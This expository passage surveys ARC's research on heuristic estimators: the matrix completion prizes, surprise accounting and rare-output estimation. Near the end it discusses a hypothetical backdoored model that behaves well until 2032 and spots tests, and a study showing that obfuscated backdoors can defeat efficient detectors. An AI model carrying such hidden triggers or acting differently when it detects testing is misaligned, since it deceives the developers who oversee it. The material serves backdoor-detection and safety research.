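On 3 May 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices. The first was whether, given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the whole diagonal, one can tell in about n × m steps if any PSD completion exists. The second was whether, given an n × n matrix A and m entries of the product of A and its transpose, one can find a PSD matrix that agrees with those entries in the same time. The product itself is always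 PSD, but when m is small, computing all of it takes far longer than n × m steps. An answer could be an algorithm or a proof of impossibility that relied on any hardness assumption in the published literature. ARC also offered smaller prizes for anything that helped it realise it should give up.

These targets were much clearer than those in the ELK contest. A mathematician could work on them without knowing anything about alignment, and ARC expected a correct answer to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

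Nobody gave a complete answer, and in December 2023 ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* closed the contest with three prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a relevant paper, and another to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to computing a particular matrix norm. The third went to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos, whose comment on *prizes for matrix completion problems* considers filling every gap with 0 and checking whether the result is PSD, which amounts to finding the smallest eigenvalue of a sparse matrix. They thought this suggested, but did not prove, that the first question is hard to answer to high precision.

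The precision requirement turned out to be the main obstacle. ARC allowed a small error ε but wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each extra decimal place would add little work. In a comment on *prizes for matrix completion problems*, the organisers said they strongly suspected that no such method exists for the first question. In its closing post, ARC guessed that a method whose running time grew with a power of 1/ε was possible, though challenging to find.

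A few weeks later, Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, gave methods of that kind for both questions by treating them as optimisation problems and using recent fast solvers. For the first question, Angell's bound on the running time grows at least tenfold with each extra decimal place. This fits ARC's guess but leaves the original questions open.

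The bounties helped ARC decide what to require of an estimator. In early 2023, ARC had hoped that one set of arguments would give non-negative estimates for the variance of every possible weighted sum. After the contest, it expected this to be too hard to compute and adopted a weaker requirement. Given a particular weighted sum and a proof that its variance is non-negative, the estimator should give a non-negative estimate for that variance. It may still imply a negative variance for other sums.

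### Requirements that conflict

ARC had another reason to relax its requirements. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had proved that some of them almost certainly cannot be met together. A chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), covers joint work at ARC on estimating how often a circuit of logical operations outputs 1.

The chapter begins with an encouraging example, estimating how often a logical formula is true. Each formula has five clauses, all of which must hold, and a clause fails only when three particular variables all have the wrong values. A clause therefore holds for 7/8 of inputs, and on average a formula is true for (7/8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 51%, of them. An estimate for a particular formula can improve on this average by taking into account where the formula uses each variable and where it uses the variable's negation. Neyman combined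 this information by linear regression, a standard way of weighting several predictors. Across ten thousand random formulas with ten variables, the estimates accounted for 78% of the variation in how often a formula was true. But regression can return a negative probability, because it only minimises squared error. If the true probability is 0.1, estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 have the same squared error.

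Neyman then gives an efficient algorithm that satisfies versions of linearity and respect for proofs suited to these circuits. Linearity here requires the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of the estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1. The algorithm collects all the linear constraints that the arguments prove, adds those that linearity requires, and finds a set of estimates that satisfies them all. These two requirements are therefore fairly easy to meet. But information that ought to be irrelevant can change the algorithm's estimates, and the estimates may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

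Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can keep every estimate within that range while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and PP includes problems such as deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Almost no computer scientists expect the two classes to be equal.

Linearity helps explain why the extra requirement is so demanding. It makes the estimate for a circuit with n inputs equal to the average of 2<sup>n</sup> estimates, one for each setting of the inputs. If a proof shows that the circuit never outputs 1, the overall estimate must be 0, and if none of the separate estimates may be negative, each of them must be 0 too. One short proof then determines exponentially many estimates, including many that nobody will ever ask for. In the weaker version that ARC adopted,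 a proof about all settings no longer has to determine the estimate for each one, and the estimator needs a separate proof for each setting that matters.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Since linearity and respect for proofs still allowed unreasonable estimators, ARC looked for another property to rule them out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have given a higher one.

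The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any digits, one would guess 4.5 for each, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate starts at 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so an argument that computes it should raise the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which should bring the estimate back to 90. Given all twenty digits, the estimator should return the exact sum.

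Now suppose the estimator knows only the first digit and has to guess what its estimate will be once it has seen the second. It should answer 90.5, because it has no reason to expect the next digit to be above or below 4.5. The general rule, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are all in Π. It copies the law of iterated expectations from probability theory. A companion property, error orthogonality, says that the error left after seeing Π should look unrelated to any estimate based on part of Π. In symbols,

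G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π<sub>1</sub>) | Π<sub>2</sub>) = 0

whenever Π<sub>1</sub> and Π<sub>2</sub> are both contained in Π. If the estimate of X helped to predict the error in the estimate of Y, the estimator should already have used it.

Both equations are exact, but an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own future estimate and returning its current one, without being any better at other questions. The equations also provide little guidance on estimating simple quantities, since even the simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

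The paper therefore considers a version that an outsider could measure, which replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over some distribution of quantities Y. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X is 0, which means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. For example, let Y = 2c<sub>1</sub> + 3c<sub>2</sub>, where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c<sub>2</sub> is right on average, but its error is 2c<sub>1</sub>, and the average of 2c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>1</sub> is 2. So the estimate is not accurate with respect to c<sub>1</sub>, and adding 2c<sub>1</sub> would make it exact.

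ARC wanted accuracy with respect to many predictors at once, so that the estimator would have to merge different arguments sensibly. Linear regression achieves this if one can compute the right weights. The paper shows that computing them can be intractable even for a simple problem, estimating the average product of n jointly normal variables from their covariances. The answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables, and an argument can supply part of the sum. But finding the exact regression weights for two such partial sums, each easy to compute, is as hard as 3SAT, a problem widely believed to have no efficient algorithm. Approximating the weights by sampling may take exponentially many samples. The paper conjectures that no other efficient way of merging the partial sums is accurate either.

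Judging estimators by accuracy can also favour the wrong one. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, each made by taking one entry from every row and column. One can estimate it from the row totals, the column totals, or the total of the whole matrix. For matrices with random normal entries, the regression that combines these estimates adds multiples of the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the whole-matrix estimate. Consider a 2 × 2 matrix with a 4 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. Its permanent is 0, and so are the row and column estimates, but the whole-matrix estimate is 2. The regression formula therefore gives a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate gives 0, but that method isn't accurate over any natural distribution of matrices.

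*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* therefore rejects accuracy as a formal version of the principle and leaves open what the right version would be. Most of this work was done in 2023. By the time the paper came out in October 2024, ARC was concentrating on a different approach, modeling the statistics of a network's internal activations.

### Using the list as a test

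The list of properties gave critics of ARC's plan specific requirements to check. A single calculation that ends in −1.2 disqualifies an estimator, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In the ELK contest, by contrast, ARC had to judge whether a story about tiny machines or hidden messages was coherent.

Passing the formal tests would show much less than failing them. Neyman's algorithm has the two properties ARC relied on most, but ARC still did not want it, and ARC had to appeal to the informal property about irrelevant arguments to explain why. ARC also rejected accuracy as a requirement, partly because it excluded an estimate of the permanent that looked sensible. In both cases the final test was whether researchers found the estimates reasonable. ARC was open about this, and gave its reasons whenever it weakened or dropped a requirement. This is a normal way to look for a definition,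 but it makes the number of requirements met at any moment a poor measure of how close ARC was to finding one.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a better test of success in 2022. The test was to collect informal heuristic arguments that mathematicians already find convincing, such as the one for twin primes, and translate each into the estimator's language. The estimator should then reach the expected answer and stay near it whatever other arguments an opponent adds. To prevent people from cheating by writing the expected answers into the program, they planned to test proposals on a large private set of examples. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They added that without a formal definition they could not rule out bias in their judgement.

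An estimator that passed such a test would be strong evidence that ARC had found the right rules for arguments about numbers, but it would not be enough for ELK. Checking every input is a valid argument under these rules, but it explains almost nothing. The 2022 paper only sketches how to penalise an explanation for its length, an idea that ARC developed in 2024. ELK would also require finding the arguments for a large neural network, which Christiano had named as the plan's main technical risk.

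## Surprise accounting, 2024

ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments set requirements for estimates but did not develop a way to measure how much an argument explains. In June 2024, while explaining why it preferred heuristic arguments to proofs, ARC proposed a measure called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how surprising a behaviour remains given the explanation and how surprising the explanation itself is.

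### Where proofs fall short

Formal verification means proving that a program, here a neural network, behaves as intended. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but larger networks have far too many possible inputs. ARC therefore funded a search for shorter proofs that rely on understanding how a particular network works.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers worked out that each network gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number that gets the most.

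They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. Three of them show the trade-off between a proof's length, which the researchers measured by the arithmetic it takes to check, and the tightness of its guarantee:

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it checks all 17 million or so inputs | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
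| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes only 16 times less computation than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points.

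Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. Among the short proofs, the guarantees were tighter when the simplified picture of the network was closer to what it actually did. Small, patternless parts of the network that nobody could explain weakened the guarantees, because a proof has to assume that these parts cause as much error as they could. When the researchers replaced three of the network's matrices with simple approximations, the worst-case error from combining them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggested that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones.

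ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to cover every way a network's parts might interact, and proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, when ARC wrote this, nobody had proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. A heuristic argument presumes that the digits have no structure and gives 1/10. Researchers who study image models already reason this way. When they find a curve-detecting neuron that feeds a later curve detector, they assume without proof that no other neuron cancels its signal.

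The compact-proofs study covers only one kind of tiny network, so ARC was extrapolating. But larger networks have more layers through which worst-case errors can grow, so the problem seems unlikely to get easier with size.

### Two kinds of surprise

Proof length and tightness come in different units, so there is no obvious way to compare a short, loose proof with a long, tight one. ARC measures the corresponding properties of a heuristic explanation in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The formula is:

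Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that just happen to hold. A fact that follows from the rest of the explanation adds nothing, because it could not have turned out otherwise. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

Surprise accounting gives no credit for simply checking every input, which counted as a valid argument under the 2022 rules. Each successful check is a fact that holds for no apparent reason, so it adds as much surprise to the explanation as it removes from the result, and the total stays the same.

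### The circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the formula with a circuit that has eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. Seven gates in the top half combine these inputs into a single value over three layers, seven gates in the bottom half combine the same inputs into a second value, and a final gate combines the two values. Each of these gates is either an AND, which outputs TRUE only if both of its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which needs only one. Some of the wires leading into them have a NOT gate, which reverses the value. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

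Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the result is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits. The empty explanation adds no bits, so the total is also 256.

The first step is to notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. Over 256 inputs this comes to 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit of explanation gives a total of 107.25. The explanation reduces the total by almost 150 bits, although it is far from a proof that the output is always TRUE.

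The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two wires into the final gate, and each could have gone either way, so this observation adds 15 bits of surprise. The pattern means that paired values in the first layer are always opposite, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves with each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. Because the inputs differ slightly more often than by chance, the probability of this drops from 25% to 21.875%. The remaining surprise falls to 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17 bits.

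Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes 7 bits to state. By De Morgan's laws, reversing both inputs of an AND gate and replacing it with an OR reverses its output. The paired values therefore stay opposite in every layer. The final OR gate always receives one TRUE and one FALSE, so it must output TRUE, and no surprise remains.

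| Observation added | Its cost | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 15 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND and OR gates swap between the halves | 7 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it gives almost no net saving until the explanation also includes how the AND and OR gates are arranged. A search that added one observation at a time could easily miss it. This could be a problem for ARC because it hoped to find explanations by gradient descent, which also proceeds in small steps.

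### When an explanation is complete

Whether 23 bits is a good score depends on how much optimisation, or selection, went into making the circuit behave this way. ARC built the circuit by choosing the gates of the top half at random, working out the bottom half with De Morgan's laws, and joining the two with an OR gate. Of all circuits with this layout, one in 2<sup>23</sup> has the pattern that the explanation describes. Picking out such a circuit therefore takes 23 bits of selection, which matches the score, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless the construction happened to contain some further pattern.

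If the total surprise is much higher than the amount of selection, part of the behaviour is still an unexplained coincidence, and the search for an explanation should continue. This comparison gave ARC a way to judge whether a search had gone far enough, which the builder and breaker game did not provide.

The best explanation for the circuit was a proof, but that won't always be so. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table, unless an account of how the network generalises has a lower total surprise.

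Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a trained network, but ARC later pointed out that the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit. An explanation is incomplete if its total surprise exceeds that limit, and may still be incomplete if it doesn't.

ARC planned to use surprise as a training objective. It would start with a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as a statistical model of the network's internal activations. Gradient descent would then reduce the total surprise while the network was being trained, so that the explanation could reflect how training had selected the network, including any hidden backdoor. Developers could use the finished explanation to check the network's properties, detect anomalies or elicit latent knowledge.

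In the comments, a reader pointed out that the circuit example starts from a fact already checked on every input. Developers want to know whether a model will ever do something bad, and they can't check every input. ARC answered that they could start with a weaker claim based on sampling, such as that the model does the bad thing less than one time in a million. They would then find the best explanation of that claim and see how likely the bad behaviour is according to that explanation.

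For example, suppose someone knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99% of inputs. Without an explanation, the surprise would still be about 241 bits. The 23-bit explanation would probably remain the best one, and it implies that the output is always TRUE. ARC said in the same exchange, though, that for events too rare to find by sampling, it was already considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

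### The dependence on a prior

Surprise accounting is much like minimum description length, a method for choosing between statistical models of a dataset. That method selects the model that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data given the model. ARC compared surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, a closely related score that penalises a model for having more parameters.

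When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, ARC replied that the two methods share a basic idea but solve different problems. If the dataset is the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would replace the circuit with something much simpler that always outputs TRUE, such as "x<sub>1</sub> OR NOT x<sub>1</sub>". Surprise accounting keeps the circuit and evaluates explanations of why it behaves as it does. ELK needs this kind of explanation, because a simpler model that makes the same forecasts as the predictor would not reveal how the predictor arrives at them.

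The number of bits in both methods depends on prior expectations. Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit, since the explanation also has to identify which gate it is. The circuit has 15 two-input gates, so specifying one of them would take nearly 4 bits. ARC replied that its example assumes a "reference class", a population of circuits from which this one might have come. In that population, every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every wire has an even chance of having a NOT gate. ARC admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. With eight equally likely kinds of gate, noticing an OR would have taken 3 bits.

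The empty explanation scores 256 bits and the full one 23, so a few extra bits would not change which looks better. The choice matters more for deciding whether an explanation is complete, because that requires comparing its score with an amount of optimisation that is itself uncertain. In a network with billions of parameters, a slightly different assumption about each parameter could change the total by billions of bits.

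ARC said this arbitrariness was one obstacle to formalising the method. It wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on "subjective" ones that match no precise probability distribution. It was preparing a paper on these questions, but said the core issue remained unresolved and much of the accounting was still somewhat ambiguous or informal. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* came out that October, but its main subject is whether an estimator can predict its own errors, so it may not be the paper ARC meant.

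Even with a fixed reference class, it is unclear what the "surprise of the explanation" should measure in a neural network. An outside researcher who tried to apply the method to existing interpretability techniques found three plausible measures: the length of the explanation, the information it gives about the network's internal values, and the computation needed to use it. The first two agree for ARC's circuit, but the researcher could not establish how they relate in general.

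### An estimate without a score

Alongside its June post, ARC released a draft, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024), about a network like those in the compact-proofs study, except that it finds the largest of ten numbers instead of four. The draft estimates the average probability that this network assigns to the correct answer when all ten numbers are different.

For each possible largest number, the method estimates how much attention the network gives to that number and to the others, the resulting scores for the possible answers, and the final probability of the correct answer. At each step, it divides the range of possible values into ten equally likely groups and stores the average of each. Where working out how two quantities are related would take too much computation, it treats them as independent. The calculation took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

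The estimate for the trained network was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every parameter. The estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

ARC noted that Wu's estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the lower bounds from the proofs. This is expected of a method that approximates errors instead of assuming the worst about them. But the comparison is loose, because the main results on proofs are for four numbers and an estimate that is 2.5 points too high would be useless as a guarantee.

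Wu did not calculate the total surprise, which the draft lists as an open question. The draft sets a limit of roughly the number of parameters in the network, or less if the network's behaviour isn't sensitive to their exact values. Wu strongly suspected that the explanation exceeded this limit and was not sure that anyone could bring it under. Wu also found it confusing to separate the argument from the estimator that processes it, and treated them as one object. This makes the accounting harder, because the formula counts what is in the explanation but not what is built into the estimator.

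### The measure's role since 2024

In October 2024, ARC listed measuring the quality of explanations as an open subproblem. It described surprise accounting as a potential solution, but "an informal framework with many missing details". A year later it adopted a different standard, under which a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC wrote in the announcement that it had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough, so surprise accounting had not become one in practice.

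ARC kept surprise accounting as a definition of full understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, presents a collection of very small networks. It says that someone fully understands one of these networks if their estimate of its accuracy leaves no more total surprise than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC considers this standard harder to meet than matching sampling and says it is less focused on it. For practical purposes, ARC compares an estimate's squared error with the computation used to produce the estimate.

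The same post applies surprise accounting to a trained network with ten parameters. The network reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. It decides by comparing the two numbers after multiplying each by its own positive weight, and the weights differ between six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the right answer follows from which weight is larger. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048.

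ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| What one has to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which weight is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the weights are almost equal in each of two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the remaining surprise is close to 0. ARC judged that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used to select the network, because training probably had to make those weights nearly equal. This check is weaker than the one for the circuit, which ARC had built itself. If each of the ten parameters uses 32 bits, the weights contain 320 bits, and that upper limit alone could not show that 40 was low enough.

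Checking the regions one at a time would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon contain far more surprise than the weights contain bits. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and believed it had more or less reached full understanding, though it was less sure. For one with 432 parameters, ARC could work out what several of the neurons compute but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

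## Tests by application, 2024 to early 2025

ARC also judged explanations by what people could do with them. By this standard, an explanation is good enough if it solves a well-defined safety task, whatever its total surprise. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview published in October 2024, described these tasks.

### From explanations to alignment

The overview is built around a diagram in which an arrow from one problem to another means that solving the first should help with the second. Heuristic explanations are at the root. The arrows lead from there to ELK and to "alignment robustness", which means that a model keeps trying to do what people want even on inputs unlike those in its training. Three tasks connect the root to these goals:

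- Low probability estimation means estimating how likely a model is to do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to find by random sampling.
- Mechanistic anomaly detection is the plan that ARC had set out in late 2022.
- Safe distillation is ARC's name for a variant of anomaly detection that applies when people can formally specify what they want the model to report.

ARC also wrote in the overview that a few of the strategies in the ELK report were related to heuristic explanations, but that it was no longer pursuing most of the others.

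ARC then listed seven further subproblems that it was working on, all of them unfinished:

| Subproblem | What ARC still needed |
|---|---|
| Measuring quality | The missing details of surprise accounting |
| Capacity allocation | A way to concentrate on behaviours that could be catastrophic, because explaining everything a model does is probably too hard |
| Cherry-picking | A way to search for explanations without biasing the resulting estimates |
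| Form of representation | A format for explanations that do not amount to a probability distribution over the model's activations |
| Formal desiderata | A list of properties that an explanation can actually satisfy |
| No-coincidence principle | Grounds for thinking that every possible behaviour has an explanation |
| Empirical regularities | A way to handle weights that merely match an average in the data, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess |

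A commenter on ARC's overview praised the explanation but thought that too much depended on heuristic explanations, the root of the overview's diagram. The commenter had seen only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for putting them there, and no results. ARC did have one result by then, from an experiment on low probability estimation.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) of ARC explained the purpose of such estimates by imagining a date-checking model, like the one Filan had described to Xu, that behaves well until 2032 and then does something completely different. Testers could give it news articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect the test because the articles name an implausible president.

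With a good estimator, the testers would not need to find an article convincing enough to set off the bad behaviour. They could leave the president's name and other details random, so that a few of the possible articles would set it off. The estimator might detect that three neurons each check one detail, and that the behaviour would follow if all three fired together. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of the behaviour.

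Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a much simpler version of this task on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Instead of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event in which the model ranks one particular token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely to come next. The models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

The inputs came from eight distributions, each of which draws every token independently. They include strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code that always ends in a colon, capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed", random English words, random Spanish words, and lists such as "A for American R for Return". Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

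For each model and distribution, the researchers ran 2<sup>32</sup> random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probability of each output token. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 2<sup>16</sup> times, or 65,536, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts for a thousandth as much. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately, using gradients to identify which tokens favour the rare output. The other, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, takes a random walk through whole inputs,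 changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The second kind, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activations. Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations just before the output and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Sorting the samples makes it possible to count the pairs that produce the target token without checking each one. If there were 43 such pairs, the estimate would be about one in 100 million. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

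The researchers scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, which many methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted formula before scoring them.

Both versions of importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition and then the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat the best constant guess, which was used in place of naive sampling. The version of importance sampling that adjusts tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. ARC reported in its overview that the method inspired by heuristic explanations did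 better than naive sampling but worse than methods that search for bad inputs.

Wu and Hilton had chosen probabilities too small for naive sampling to work, so outperforming it was a weak test. The distinction between white-box methods, which use a model's internals, and black-box methods, which do not, was also less sharp than the names suggest. When an audience member asked what made the quadratic method white-box, Hilton answered that it uses the final hidden layer, and that ARC hoped for methods that would use the intermediate layers much more. Hilton also called the distinction somewhat arbitrary because the black-box methods used gradients.

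Wu and Hilton still preferred activation extrapolation in the long run because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as one in 2<sup>256</sup>. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them, whereas activation extrapolation might offer something new.

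The experiment left out most of what makes the real problem hard. Tokens in real text are not independent, and developers could simply filter out a single forbidden token. The behaviours that worry ARC probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Later work on rare outputs

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models, distributions and true probabilities. They objected to the formula Wu and Hilton fitted before scoring, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own loss function stays finite when an estimate is zero, and it has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

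They also introduced a method that works on activations. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and varies the survivors, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If a tenth survived each of eight rounds, the estimate would be one in 100 million.

When the loss treated errors in both directions about equally, this method beat all three older methods tested on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new method when the loss punished underestimates heavily. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The 2024 ranking, which put the black-box methods first, therefore depended partly on how Wu and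 Hilton scored the estimates.

These comparisons are least reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its "true" probability is a rough estimate. The new method also isn't the kind of explanation ARC wanted, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the last layer's activations, treating their coordinates as independent after rescaling.

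Parulekar and Liu describe other recent work on different versions of the problem. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value statistics to forecast how often rare behaviours will appear when many more people use a model. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, by steering its activations to make such answers more common and then correcting for the change. ARC moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

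### Whether a detector can recognise a backdoor

Anomaly detection requires a detector to tell a dangerous input from an ordinary one by examining the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1, from a class of functions known to both players.
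2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The two cases would then look the same, and the defender could only guess.

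With unlimited computation, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The main theorem is that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Suppose the class can produce every pattern on 1,000 equally likely inputs. If ε is 1/1,000, the attacker can flip a function's answer on one of them and get a function that looks just as ordinary as the original.

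If ε is much smaller than that, the backdoored function must be unusual for its class. The defender can repeatedly learn a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, then evaluate each new function on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include a point where f and f* differ, so the new functions usually agree with f on that input. If most of them disagree with the suspect function there, the defender reports a backdoor.

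This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker flips the circuit's output on the trigger input, then obfuscates the circuit, scrambling it so that efficient algorithms cannot determine how it works.

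So no efficient detector can work for every possible model if it sees only the finished model and the input. That is a serious result for ARC, which wants methods that work in the worst case, but it may not apply to ARC's actual plan. In the proof, a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the backdoor could easily find the trigger. Developers have a model's training data and full training history, which might serve the same purpose as the key. ARC also planned to search for explanations during training. Christiano and colleagues thought that ordinary training was unlikely to produce their construction but could well produce a network that was obfuscated in a looser sense.

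They did find one class of functions for which looking inside is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following a branch after each check, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random. Each leaf that is at least 21 checks deep receives at most one input in 2<sup>21</sup>, so fewer than one input in 2,000 reaches any leaf that deep.

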